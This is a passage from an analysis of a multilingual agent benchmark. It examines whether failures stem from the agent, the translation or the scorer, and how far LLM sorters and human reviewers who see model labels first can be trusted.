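This is consistent with the finding that the agent causes most failures, because the two figures measure different things. The main score counts a task as solved if any of its three runs succeeds, so most of the agent's errors don't lower it. Others are offset by the 320 pairs that Claude solved in translation but never in English. A translation defect that breaks every run has no such offset. How much of the blame falls on the agent and how much on the translation therefore depends on whether a developer cares about single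 runs or the best of three.

### The effect of the order

The order of the list matters when a failure has two causes. If the agent came before translation, the agent's share would be higher than 55%. To their credit, the team chose the order less flattering to their own test.

A different rule attributes a failure to the agent, not the scorer, when the agent corrects its own mistake and the scorer then counts too many actions. Mismatched action counts account for 10.6 of the 17.0 points by which Claude's failure rate rises outside English. Many of these are real errors, such as deleting both contacts. But if one in ten were a harmless correction, attributing those to the scorer instead would shift about 6% of the gap and reduce the agent's share to 49%.

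*BabelArena* (2026) reports a similar exercise with 1,600 failed runs, and also counts only one main cause for each. Its rule for stray Chinese text in non-Chinese tasks is that the agent is at fault if it wrote the text, and the benchmark is at fault if a tool returned the text untranslated. Reviewers can apply this rule consistently, but it is less clear what they should do when an agent copies the tool's Chinese into its reply.

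The alternative is to allow each failure several labels. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of agents that test computer systems for security holes, allows any number of nine causes for each failed run. For translated tests, separately counting the failures labelled translation only, agent only and both would show how much the result depends on the order of the list.

### Models as sorters

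Language models are not very good at finding the step where a run went wrong. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of failed multi-agent runs. Claude Opus 5 identified the step that caused the failure in 51% of the shorter records and 36% of the longer ones. It identified the agent responsible more often, in 67% of the shorter records and 82% of the longer ones.

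Experts disagree about this too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three specialists mark the steps that caused the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three specialists marked only 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. The paper argues that many failures have more than one defensible explanation, and that tests with one official answer make models look worse than they are. For *ReCast* (2026), three models from different developers each named the step at fault in 1,496 failed runs, and all three named the same step in 766.

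Deciding whether the translation, the scorer or the agent caused a failure is easier than finding one step among thirty, particularly with a successful English run for comparison. These accuracy figures therefore don't apply directly to OmnilingualGAIA2. Still, a model that has read the English may miss a second meaning in the translation, as a human translator can, and will then classify the agent's choice of that meaning as an agent error.

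A related model may also share the agent's blind spots. Caciolai and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in their separate analysis of writing systems. Using models from different developers might help, since a study by In and colleagues found that combining different models matched the specialists better than asking one model several times.

Caciolai and colleagues report that the sorter in their main analysis tended to label borderline scoring faults as translation defects. The 34.5% attributed to translation is therefore probably slightly too high, and the 10.1% attributed to scoring too low.

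### Reviewers who see the label first

To check the sorting, five linguists reviewed 149 of the failures in seven languages. They saw the English task, the translation, the answer key, the agent's final answer, the cause the judging model had assigned and, where there was one, the model's explanation. They could confirm the cause, replace it or call the case undecidable. They called nine cases undecidable and confirmed the model's cause in 128 of the other 140, or 91.4%.

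At face value, this agreement is high enough to support the main result. The linguists confirmed 84 of the 91 agent labels, and reducing the agent's share by the proportion rejected would still leave it with about 51% of the failures. But seven of the twelve rejections were in Japanese, where reviewers confirmed only 15 of 22 labels and moved several failures from the agent to the translation. The sorter may be worse at Japanese, or the Japanese reviewers may have been more independent, and the figures fit either explanation.

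Reviewers who see an answer before forming their own tend to accept it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 paid online workers, who labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions. When they worked unaided, 40% of GPT-4's labels matched the majority's choices, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's labels first. Using the assisted labels as the standard raised GPT-4's apparent F1 from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers were the same. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar effect among expert annotators, whose agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

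Professional translators seem to resist this better, at least when they are marking errors. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave translators texts in which a model had highlighted possible errors, and planted some errors that the model had not highlighted. These translators found 71% of the planted errors, while translators who worked without highlights found 56%. But the correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53 when both had seen the highlights, so agreement between people who start from the same suggestions is weaker evidence than it appears.

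The linguists at Meta were somewhere between these cases. They were professionals who had both texts, but they had to choose between causes that could each be plausible, which is closer to labelling themes than to spotting a wrong word. The true rate of agreement is probably below 91.4%, by an unknown amount. The linguists also didn't see the full record of each run, so they could have missed cases where the agent searched the phone carelessly or was misled by the phone's data.

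A better check would hide the label until the reviewer had chosen a cause, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did with a model's suggestions in a different labelling task. If hiding it is impractical, the team could attach deliberately wrong labels to some failures and count how many the reviewers confirm. With only 140 cases to judge again, either check would take little work.
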